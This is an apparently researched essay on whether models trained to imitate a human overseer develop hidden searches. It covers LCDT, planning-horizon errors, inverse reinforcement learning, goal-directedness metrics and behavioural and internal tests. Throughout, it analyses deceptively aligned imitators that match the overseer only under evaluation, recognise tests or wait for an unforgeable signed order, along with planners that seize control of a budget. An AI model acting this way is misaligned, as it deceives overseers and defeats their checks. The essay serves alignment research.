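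Suppose an LCDT agent aims to output whatever HCH would. Its output doesn't affect what HCH would say, so there is no causal link for LCDT to cut, and the agent picks the answer HCH is most likely to give. It can use all its search ability to find that answer, including to decide which parts of the tree to simulate in detail. Yudkowsky's attention director is thus a deliberate part of the design. Hubinger argued that the agent would still be safe, because the difference between its output and HCH's is the only thing it both cares about and can influence without going through another agent.

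The cuts matter if the agent can alter its own internal model of HCH. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory would have a reason to change that model so that every simulated person always gives the same answer, since this would be easier to match. An LCDT agent treats the simulated people's decisions as beyond its influence, so it has no reason to make this change.

### Whether the danger moves into the simulation

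Harris, summarizing the Bob story, noted that the copy would still be a full-blown consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions for their consequences, with all the risks that entails. The commenter dxu, working from a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's views, argued that a model that doesn't copy the target's planning closely enough loses the part that produces useful results, while one that does also copies any deception the target would engage in.

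Hubinger accepted that a model that imitates a deceptive target will deceive, so he proposed imitating a target that wouldn't. He thought the targets that are both safe and powerful enough to be competitive are too slow to run directly, so developers need a model that imitates them without adding deception of its own. He also thought HCH was probably not capable enough, and hoped that similar agents could safely pursue stronger objectives.

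This limited claim seems right. If an overseer misleads the council about how long a closure will last, an imitator of that overseer will too, whichever decision theory it uses. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception, but he argued in the comments on the LCDT post that the simulator would at least have no incentive to hide how its simulation worked, which might make it easier to inspect.

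### Agents inside the simulation

Joe Collman raised a problem with LCDT. Anything that reproduces a person's behaviour across all the relevant situations also behaves like an agent, so a good test for agents should count the simulation, or parts of it, as agents. The LCDT agent then can't reason properly about how to improve its simulation. Suppose it considers giving more computing time to a simulated engineer who is checking the bridge's bearings. The extra time would improve the final answer through the engineer's decision, so the agent cuts that path and sees no benefit.

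Hubinger called this a real concern. He said an LCDT agent would try to simulate people without using agents, which could be safer than running agents inside the model but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman replied that parts that aren't agents individually can act as an agent together, as they do in a human. If LCDT lets the model treat a simulated engineer as a collection of parts, it is hard to see what stops the model from treating the real overseer the same way. Shimi and Hubinger admit in their post that the guarantees disappear if the diagram represents a person as a mechanism with no part labelled as an agent.

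Correct labels don't prevent every problem either. One commenter imagined an agent swapping the wires behind two buttons just before someone presses one. This changes what the person's choice does without influencing the choice, so LCDT doesn't rule it out. The reply was that the agent would make no effort to hide the swap, so overseers could catch it in training.

Collman also showed that the cuts can make an agent's expectations inconsistent. An LCDT agent that considers burning someone's kite has to expect that person to keep steering the kite left and right as often as before. Hubinger was willing to accept this inconsistency because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and the agent learns about the world separately.

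Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in deliberately inaccurate models of the world, thought LCDT could be a useful but imperfect way to suppress deception. He noted that the LCDT post doesn't settle where the diagram comes from. In a learned model, a single point might represent both the people in a factory and its conveyor belts, and it would be unclear whether to label that point an agent.

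### Strategic thought close to the malign kind

The commenter TekhneMakre doubted that imitation could be a capable model's only goal, because a model that imitates a planner has to reason about distant consequences and organize its own thinking strategically, which already means trying to do things other than imitate. TekhneMakre thought that such algorithms are very close to malign ones, and that training pushes them away only as far as needed to give good answers on the training set.

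Hubinger agreed that a model that understands distant consequences would by default have goals about them, but denied that it must. LCDT was meant to describe an agent worth aiming for, and he thought getting training to produce one was the hardest part of his plan. Developers would have to check that an early model belonged to the safe class before it could deceive anyone, and keep it in that class through all further training. The tools for this check did not yet exist, and the plan included developing them.

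Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. This seemed to him more natural than learning a separate goal of matching HCH, since the model has to do HCH's planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that such training alone wouldn't produce the goal of matching HCH, though he expected it to produce a proxy goal instead. He still thought myopia was a more natural target than obedience to humans, because developers already know how to build myopic optimizers if these don't need to be competitive, but can't build an optimizer that obeys humans, even a weak one.

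Ngo's alternative is close to a faithful simulation. A preference for short programs probably favours such a simulation because it doesn't need the second search that an imitation-seeking optimizer runs. That search becomes more valuable when the target is too large to simulate in full. A model that has to reproduce thirty-one people's work in one go does better if it can choose whom to simulate and whose answers to guess, unless training has already built those shortcuts into the simulation.

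## Errors in the copied planning and faults in the overseer

A model whose inner search pursues the overseer's goals can still do harm. It may plan for those goals in ways she never would, and an accurate copy of her reasoning would also reproduce any faults she has.

### Planning without the overseer's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn roughly the process behind them, which involves planning, if the model is biased toward reasonably simple explanations. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it may end up with a planning process that isn't aligned with the human's, probably has instrumental goals, and could be dangerous. In Krueger's example, the human plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but the model learns to plan without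 that limit.

Suppose the overseer wants the bridge closed for as few days as possible, but only looks three years ahead because the council's budget runs for three years. She can patch the bearings, which closes the bridge for 3 days every year. She can replace them, which closes it for 8 days at the start and 1 day every year. She can also fight the council for permanent control of the roads budget. The dispute would close the bridge for 40 days, but afterwards she could arrange all repairs so that it never closes again. Over *T* years, the three options close the bridge for 3*T*, 8 + *T* and 40 days.

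| Years considered | Patch | Replace | Take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| 50 | 150 | 58 | 40 |

The overseer patches the bearings. A model with the same goal but a ten-year planning horizon replaces them, which she might welcome. With a fifty-year horizon, the model takes control of the budget. With an unlimited horizon, it always chooses the option with the fewest closures per year, whatever its initial cost. An engineer who checked only the model's goal would miss the difference in horizon, because the goal matches hers.

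Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that the mistakes may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model so that it can't learn anything like planning. He also noted that the human may have information the model lacks, in which case the model may learn something very different from her planning.

### Whether the training data rule out dangerous planning

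In a later discussion, Michael Cohen accepted that imitation should produce a learned optimizer, and thought that was the point of imitating humans, who are weak, conservative and lazy optimizers. At first he took Krueger to be worried about a model that plans as a human does but for a slightly inhuman goal, which he didn't expect to cause a catastrophe. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning by most reasonable standards. For example, a planner with no limit on how far ahead it plans doesn't need to store a number of years.

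Cohen answered that the data would rule this out. A Bayesian predictor would consider, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the human pursues that goal with planning powerful enough to take over the world. The human's recorded behaviour doesn't include taking over the world, so the predictor would immediately reject all of these hypotheses. A hypothesis of human-like planning for a slightly incorrect goal might survive.

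The bridge example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the fifty-year hypothesis is 20 bits simpler than the three-year one, so it starts with about a million times the weight. The overseer then patches the bearings. If the three-year hypothesis gave that choice a probability of 0.8 and the fifty-year hypothesis gave it 0.01, the odds move by a factor of 80 towards three years. Four such choices move them by a factor of about 41 million, which outweighs the fifty-year hypothesis's initial advantage. Even a choice between patching and replacing is evidence against any horizon longer than four years, so the data can show that the overseer doesn't plan fifty years ahead even if she never has to turn down a chance to take control.

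The data can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same choices, though. If every training menu contains an option with the fewest closures at the start and in every later year, all horizons lead to the same choice and the simpler hypothesis keeps its advantage.

Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but hadn't decided how decisive it was. He thought a neural network might not learn the way a Bayesian predictor does. He imagined training as a series of "aha" moments, in which the network finds a general explanation, mixed with memorization of cases that don't fit. The network might discover planning in one of these moments and only later add the human limits and shortcuts, and the period in between would be dangerous.

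It isn't obvious what would go wrong in that window. The model's answers would differ from the overseer's, which would raise the loss, and in ordinary training nobody acts on the answers. The window seems to matter mainly if developers release the model too early, or if the planner realizes it is in training and becomes a deceptively aligned imitator, giving the expected answers to protect itself.

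Cohen and Hutter argue that training would erode such a planner. Some part of the network has to work out what the overseer would say, and the planner's only useful job during training is to approve the result. A fixed "yes" would do that just as well, so gradient descent should repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

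### Optimal plans and human plans

Cohen and Hutter's paper restates Krueger's worry as the simplicity of optimality argument. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator will therefore model some human actions as optimal, because that is their simplest description, and it will act optimally in similar situations. The optimal way to accomplish X usually involves taking control of humanity to ensure that X happens.

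Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is very thorough, but is easy to distinguish from someone who first takes over the world. They think this argument, like the rational subroutine argument, rests on confusing human planning with optimal planning.

They add that a model has to explain the whole dataset. A model that represented people as planning like humans in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be oddly complicated. Developers also couldn't easily build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognize them.

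This seems convincing against fully optimal planning, but Krueger's example needs only a horizon that is somewhat too long. Cohen and Hutter also consider that training might settle on the wrong explanation because it is so similar to the right one inside the network. They answer that an advanced algorithm will probably make the small edit that leads to the better explanation. That works if the two explanations give different answers to some training question. If every training menu has the same answer at every horizon, the edit doesn't lower the loss.

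Krueger's claims that imitation recovers planning, but imperfectly, therefore hold up well, and Cohen hardly disputes them. Cohen argues more convincingly that the result would not be extremely dangerous, at least when the data are varied and training has finished. But his argument gives much less reason to rule out moderate planning errors on kinds of questions that were missing from training.

### How exact a copy has to be

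In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a person would be exactly as aligned as that person, and said this was what interested him about Christiano's approach. But he didn't know how quickly that guarantee would weaken as the imitation became less exact.

Yudkowsky thought the safety of a model that imitates Christiano would depend on the kind of error it makes. A model that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be fairly safe. If the model's outputs are only numerically close to Christiano's, the safety guarantee disappears quickly when something clever chooses the differences. And if the only guarantee is that people can't tell the model from a human, they have no protection against anything they can't detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the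 computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, which a test of how well it solves the cube wouldn't reveal.

Yudkowsky also thought that exact imitation is generally harder than superior performance. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't distinguish from the master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped to detect harmful side effects by using a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, along with techniques for finding the situations where the model would behave worst.

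Yudkowsky later warned about imperfect copies of Bob. Edouard Harris took this to mean that even random copying errors would be deadly once the copies did vast amounts of work, and Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a seriously harmful error that nobody catches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 0.03% in thirty-one answers and about 99.995% in a million.

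Whether this objection is fatal depends on how much damage one error can do. Human organizations make many mistakes and usually survive because somebody notices. Copies of one model are probably worse at catching each other's mistakes, since they share blind spots. The objection therefore seems stronger for systematic errors than for random ones.

Cohen was less worried about moderate errors in the copied values. He pointed out that a model would have to be extremely wrong about a normal person to represent her as indifferent to human life. He also argued that an imitator wouldn't know where its values differed from hers, because a model that knew this would already contain a more accurate model of her and would do better by using it. This is a good reply for honest mistakes, but not for a deceptively aligned imitator, which does know where its values differ from hers and has its own reasons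 for keeping them different.

### Asking when uncertain

Having the model ask the overseer for help can limit copying errors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives what it describes as the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, including ones that don't reset after a mistake. Earlier results covered only what happens in the limit.

Cohen described a design of this kind in his discussion of human imitation. The model weights many hypotheses about how the human chooses actions and combines them into one prediction. Before each action, it calculates the expected amount it would learn from watching the human act. If that amount is above a threshold ε, the human chooses the action; otherwise the model does.

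The expected learning is the weighted average, over all the hypotheses, of how far each one is from the combined prediction. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight *w* and is a distance *D* from that prediction. It contributes *wD* to the average, and the other contributions can't be negative. When the model acts for itself, *wD* is therefore at most ε, which gives

*D* ≤ ε / *w*.

If ε is 0.001 and *w* is 0.1, then *D* is at most 0.01. When the overseer would certainly patch the bearings, the model assigns patching a probability of at least 99%. If *w* is only 0.001, *D* can be as high as 1 and the probability as low as 37%. The bound is therefore useful only if the true hypothesis has a reasonable weight, and Kosoy argued that an accurate description of a human brain may start with a very low weight. If no hypothesis is accurate, there is no guarantee.

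Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the trusted person would be very unlikely to take. A reinforcement learning agent trained to stay close to that imitator can exploit those actions to get more reward. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

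### Faults that a perfect copy keeps

Suppose an overseer who inspects bridges has never lied at work, but would hide a crack if she had missed it at the last inspection. She has never been in that situation, so the training data contain no lies. A perfect copy of her would still hide the crack. The commenter dxu, reconstructing Yudkowsky's views, doubted that a simple filter could remove deception and leave useful planning intact. Which plans are acceptable depends on human concepts and values, so the filter would have to be about as complicated as the whole alignment problem. Hubinger's proposal for safe imitators avoids the filter by choosing a target that wouldn't deceive, but developers would have to know that the target wouldn't deceive even in situations it has never faced.

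A good person may also stop being reliable under conditions that no human has experienced. Nobody has thought about anything for more than a lifetime, so we can't infer much from Bob's record about what a copy of him would be like after a million subjective years. Yudkowsky expected that sufficiently complicated uses of Bob would break him even if the simulation were faithful.

Developers could instead imitate only short periods of work. In the version of Christiano's scheme that Yudkowsky discussed, each simulated person works for a single day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky compared the result to a bureaucracy in which nobody understands the whole task. If the organization understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions may have no effect on how it uses that understanding. Christiano agreed that aligned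 people can together carry out harmful optimization, but he didn't think this happens without specific pressures in the system. He hoped to improve the system's abilities without introducing those pressures.

A copy might also discover that it is a copy. One participant in the discussion with Cohen asked whether an imitator might panic on realizing that its childhood memories were invented. Cohen expected it to react as the human would to the same observations. He considered such problems minor compared with the usual risks from AI, if developers train the imitator on well-adjusted people. His design would also call in a real human when the model is uncertain, which may help. But that human can see that she is real, so her answer is poor evidence of how she would react to discovering that she was a copy.

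The overseer's values can also be wrong in ordinary ways. Suppose she ignores people who live in caravans near the bridge. One schedule has a speed of 9 and a true harm of 4, but she counts a harm of only 1. By her usual formula, *s* − 3*h*, she scores it 6 and prefers it to a schedule with a speed of 5 and no harm, which scores 5. If she counted everyone, it would score −3. A perfect copy makes the same choice, and if many cities use the copy, her mistake affects people in all of them.

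### At least as safe as the person

One participant in the Bob discussion argued for imitation despite these faults. An AI that imitates humans may not be perfectly safe, but it is at least as safe as they are. If it imitates people working on AI alignment, it should be at least as likely as they are to solve alignment, and may do better because it can have more time.

The commenter's two conditions were that the model must do the kind of research the humans would actually do and that it must imitate them correctly. HCH fails to meet the first condition because people don't normally do research that way, and the commenter expected it to be worse than normal research in both safety and capability. A failure of inner alignment can violate the second condition.

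*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that imitating safe humans has safety benefits, but argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates. Developers who want more from such a model can run it faster, for longer or in larger numbers. Each of these changes makes it less like a person doing her normal work, so the safety argument weakens as the copy becomes more useful. For example, extra time might help it solve alignment, but could also put it in conditions where nobody knows how a human would behave.

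### Fidelity, service and safety

Fidelity means the model gives the answers the overseer would give. Service means its search ranks options by the overseer's goals, and safety means its actions don't cause serious harm. A model can have any one or two of these properties without the rest. The following cases show that none of them guarantees another.

| Model | Fidelity | Service | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
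| An imitation-seeking optimizer that always finds a careful overseer's answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| A planner that shares the overseer's goal of few closures but looks fifty years ahead | No | Yes | No |
| A perfect simulation of the overseer who would hide the crack | Yes | Yes | No |
| A habit-based imitator that reports every crack, including the one she would hide | No | No | Yes |

The imitation-seeking optimizer is safe here only if it can do nothing except give answers, since otherwise it might seek more computing power.

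A less faithful model can also serve the overseer better without becoming unsafe. For example, it might read all twenty schedules on a menu even though she would stop after four. Like the fifty-year planner, it searches further than she does for something she wants. To tell whether the extra search is an improvement, developers need to check both that the goal is hers and which plans the search will find.

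## What behaviour can show about the goal being served

Testers can learn a lot about an imitator's goal just by questioning it and reading its answers, especially if they choose the questions well. How much they learn depends on what they assume about how the model turns its goal into answers.

### Narrowing the weight on harm

Suppose the testers know that an imitator scores repair schedules by *s* − *wh* and picks the highest-scoring one, but they don't know *w*. Choosing (5, 0) over (6, 1) shows only that *w* is above 1. Choosing (5, 0) over (10, 2) shows that *w* is above 2.5, which rules out the original proxy search.

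When a model chooses a harmful schedule, the choice puts an upper bound on its weight, *w*. The overseer, whose weight is 3, would take (9, 1) over (5, 0), and a model that does the same must have a weight below 4. The testers can then design each new menu to test the midpoint of the remaining range. Offering (8.25, 1) against (5, 0) shows whether *w* is above or below 3.25, and offering (7.875, 1) does the same for 2.875. A model with a weight of 3 accepts the first offer and refuses the second, which leaves a range of 2.875 to 3.25. Ten more menus would shrink that range about a thousandfold.

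This can expose a proxy search that testers would almost never detect with ordinary menus. With a weight of 2.9, a proxy scores (7.95, 1) at 5.05 and ranks it above (5, 0), while the overseer scores it at 4.95 and ranks it below. But the testers need the overseer's own answer for comparison, and few people are consistent about choices this close.

They could also be wrong about the formula. A model that ranks schedules by *s* − 3*h*² agrees with the overseer on every menu so far, because squaring makes no difference when *h* is 0 or 1, and both reject (10, 2). They disagree when the menu is (5, 0) and (12, 2). The overseer scores these 5 and 6 and picks the second, while the model scores them 5 and 0 and picks the first. Somebody has to think of trying such a menu to find the difference, which is harder with real repair schedules because they have many more than two features.

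If a proxy search happens to have a weight of exactly 3, no menu will expose it. News that the overseer's weight has changed might expose it, since the proxy search's weight would stay at 3. But the imitation-seeking optimizer and the deceptively aligned imitator would respond to the news just as a faithful simulation does, because both have to predict the overseer.

### Trading a goal against a way of planning

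All these bounds assume that the model picks the option it scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually makes a similar assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without such an assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function, which defines what the agent wants, and a planner, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation.

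They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The short proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. A less contrived example is a planner that minimizes reward. If the reward is 3*h* − *s*, the three schedules on the training menu score −5, −3 and −2, and the minimizer picks the lowest, which is (5, 0). It makes the same choice as the overseer on this menu and every other, although its reward function is the negative of hers.

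More observation can't settle the matter, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and argue that this doesn't help, in three steps:

1. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the reward function and recover the policy.
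2. Given the policy, another short program can build a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always outputs this policy together with a reward of zero for everything. Degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more bits, so the negated pair is about as simple as the intended one.

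They also argue, without proving it, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how a person falls short of her own goals. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair has the shortest description. They conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what somebody else wants.

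Every pair of planner and goal that fits the whole policy predicts the same behaviour, so the choice between pairs matters for predicting a model only if something later changes the planner. For example, the overseer who patches the bridge's bearings may want as few closures as possible but look only three years ahead, or she may look fifty years ahead but care only about closures in the first three. If a developer improves a model's planning, a model with the first goal will take control of the roads budget, while one with the second will keep patching.

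Testers also never see the whole policy. A deceptively aligned imitator is one of the planner-reward pairs that fit the part they have seen. Its reward depends only on speed, and its planner gives the overseer's answers for as long as a mismatch would reduce that reward.

### What stronger assumptions recover

If the agent is known to choose optimally, much less ambiguity remains. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists three sources of the ambiguity that remains. First, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every choice optimal. Second, rescaling a reward leaves the choices unchanged, so 2*s* − 6*h* and *s* − 3*h* can't be told apart, but this is harmless. Third, the observed choices may be too few to separate two rewards that really differ. More varied environments can fix this, as the extra menus did for *w*.

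An agent that chooses somewhat at random gives away more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with entropy regularization, which favour better options but keep some randomness in their choices. How often such an agent picks an option depends on how much better it is. In the simplest case, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals β times the difference in their scores, where β measures how consistently the agent picks the better one. Suppose a model chooses (5, 0) over (10, 2) 73% of the time and over (6, 1) 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so

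β(2*w* − 5) = 1 and β(*w* − 1) = 2,

which gives *w* = 3 and β = 1. Two menus now give the weight itself, where earlier each menu only halved a range. Testers can often do this with a language model, because it assigns a probability to each answer.

Decisions that take many steps are harder to interpret, since an agent may value a step in itself or for what it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that observers can recover the reward, up to a constant, if they see an agent pursue it under two different discount factors (which set how much less a later reward counts) or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which watching two experts with the same reward is enough.

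The testers still have to make an assumption about the planner. The same percentages would come from β = −1 and the negated goal, and the testers exclude that case only by assuming that β is positive. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of behaviour, and how far a real agent can depart from a model before the inference fails. A deceptively aligned imitator departs a long way, because it doesn't choose schedules by its own goal while it is matching the overseer. Testers who fit the equations above to its answers will therefore get *w* = 3 and have no reason to doubt it.

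Recent work applies these methods to language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to reconstruct a tuned model's reward inherit the ambiguity, and tries to reduce it by including failures in the inference. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward as a separate network, which auditors can then take apart to look for reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses copies of a model saved throughout training. A second language model proposes objectives in plain words, such as conciseness for summaries, that could explain how the outputs changed. These methods are useful for finding out what training rewarded, but an imitator's saved copies would drift towards the overseer's answers in all five cases.

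### Changing what an answer does

Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent suggests a more active test, in which an evaluator changes the effects of the model's answers and checks whether the model adapts. With a language model, the evaluator can at least describe such a change in the input, without retraining the model.

Suppose answering "1" leads to (5, 0) and answering "2" leads to (6, 1). All five imitators answer 1, including the habit-based one, which always does. The testers can swap the effects, so that 1 leads to (6, 1) and 2 leads to (5, 0), and tell either the model alone or both the model and the overseer. Or they can leave the effects on the bridge unchanged and arrange that a mismatch with the overseer doesn't affect the model's parameters. The table gives the answers if the model believes what it is told.

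| Imitator | Swap, overseer also knows | Swap, only the model knows | No swap, mismatch has no consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-based | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful simulation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy search | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitation-seeking optimizer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptively aligned imitator | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When only the model knows about the swap, the proxy search can be identified because it uses that knowledge to get the schedule its objective favours. The faithful simulation has to answer as someone unaware of the swap would. As with edits to the model's internal state, the deceptively aligned imitator can be identified when a mismatch carries no penalty, and nothing distinguishes the faithful simulation from the imitation-seeking optimizer.

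The last column uses a step from Kenton and colleagues' method for separating what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. They cut the link between a thing and its effects, then check whether the agent still responds to changes in that thing. In their example, a mouse cares about its position only because that determines whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Similarly, the deceptively aligned imitator stops tracking the overseer's answers once a mismatch can't change its parameters, while the imitation-seeking optimizer keeps tracking them.

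The method's proof of correctness assumes that the agent knows about each change and responds optimally. But a model that is told nobody will check its answer may not believe it. If a deceptively aligned imitator suspects a test, it will answer 1 in the last column, and its row will be identical to the faithful simulation's.

The result also depends on which variables the testers include. If they leave out what an agent ultimately wants, the method may label one of its causes as the goal instead. Testers who leave out parameter changes and all their effects could therefore conclude that a deceptively aligned imitator wants to match the overseer for its own sake.

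The method also assigns all of a human's and a robot's decisions to a single agent when the two share a utility function, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake for future work to correct. An accurate simulation of the overseer shares her goal too, so the method could treat the two as one agent, and the testers wouldn't learn whether the model has that goal independently of her.

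### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a different idea into a number. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. To score a candidate goal, they imagine agents that pursue it with every degree of consistency, from random choice to perfect optimization, and find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices. The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better that agent predicts than a random guess:

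max over β of the average of [log *p*β(choice) − log(1/*n*)].

Here *n* is the number of options, and *p*β(choice) is proportional to exp(β × utility). In their example, a mouse that can go left or right heads for the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

All five imitators choose (5, 0) from the training menu. The overseer's goal, *s* − 3*h*, predicts this choice perfectly, so each imitator gets the maximum score for three options, about 1.10. Each also gets 1.10 for *s* − 2*h*. The deceptively aligned imitator gets these scores too, although it actually wants speed. Its score for speed is only 0.09, because (5, 0) is the second-fastest schedule, and the agent that best predicts this choice while pursuing speed picks it about 36% of the time, hardly better than chance.

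Adding the menu of (5, 0) and (10, 2) shows that the proxy search is not serving the overseer's goal. Averaged over the two menus, its choices score 0.90 for its own objective and only 0.19 for the overseer's. The deceptively aligned imitator still scores 0.90 for the overseer's goal if it expects a check.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems helps to explain this. If a system can affect its final goal only through an intermediate thing, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that thing as towards the goal. During training, when nobody carries out the answers, a deceptively aligned imitator can serve its goal only by matching the overseer. It will therefore look at least as goal-directed towards matching as towards speed.

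The authors acknowledge other limits. A system that reliably minimizes a utility scores as high as one that maximizes it, though they suggest a sign correction to distinguish the two. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility defined over its own actions, so they don't expect to learn much from scoring a language model on the text it writes. The score also covers only the situations in the sample, and they suggest interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues for separating true goals from ones that merely fit the sample.

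### Tests on language models

A model can score low on a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate these by testing each skill the task needs on its own, then simulating how well the model would do if it used those skills fully. They define goal-directedness as the model's gain over random performance divided by the gain that full use of its skills would give. For example, a model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when random choice would build 15 cm and full use of its skills would build 17 cm.

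Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were given tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below what its skills allowed.

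The models are old, but the result is still hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and suggest that other goals from fine-tuning, such as keeping answers short, may compete with it. An accurate imitation of a hurried person would also measure each block once, so failing to fully pursue the prompted goal is poor evidence that a model has its own objective.

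In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals that the prompt didn't mention. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small text mazes that it could see in full. About 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details of the layout.

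The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

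Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That explanation fits at least three of the imitators. The model could have a habit of moving towards keys, be simulating a player who expects to need one, or be running a proxy search that gives keys some value. More mazes might narrow this down, since a simulated player should stop seeking keys after reading that the maze has no doors, while a proxy search should continue. The experiment shows an unprompted pull towards keys but does not identify its source.

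### A model that passes every test

Suppose an imitator matches the overseer on every menu, memo and announced change its testers can devise. The testers have then ruled out most habits and proxies, but they can't rule out a deceptively aligned imitator that recognizes tests. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason why watching behaviour may not be enough to guarantee alignment.

Passing many tests is normally good evidence that a model matches the overseer. If testers draw 3,000 questions at random from those the model will meet in use and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that it will differ from the overseer on fewer than about one question in a thousand. But this requires the test questions to be like the later ones in every way that affects the answer. A model could wait for something the testers can't produce, such as an order carrying the city's digital signature, which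 they can't forge. Testing it on unsigned questions, however many, would not show what it does with a signed one.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the general version of this problem. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone, so cleverer analysis of the same data can't improve on them.

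More tests of the same kind don't help either, because an answer that both a faithful simulation and a deceptively aligned imitator would give doesn't change the odds of which one the model is. Unless evaluators can find evidence inside the network, those odds depend entirely on which kind of model they think training tends to produce.

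## Looking inside for the search and its goal

Researchers can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. To show that an imitator picks repair schedules by searching, they would have to find internal states that represent the schedules, find where the network compares them, and show that the answer depends on that comparison. To learn whose goal the search serves, they would also have to find out where the standard for comparing schedules comes from.

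### Reading states and swapping them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as how much harm the imitator expects from a schedule. If the probe works on new menus, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use the information, or the probe may be working it out from a copy of the menu still present in the activations. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on a network with random parameters, to see how well it does when the network has learned nothing.

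Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the answer changes, the copied activations influenced it. Ablation is a blunter version that sets part of the network to zero.

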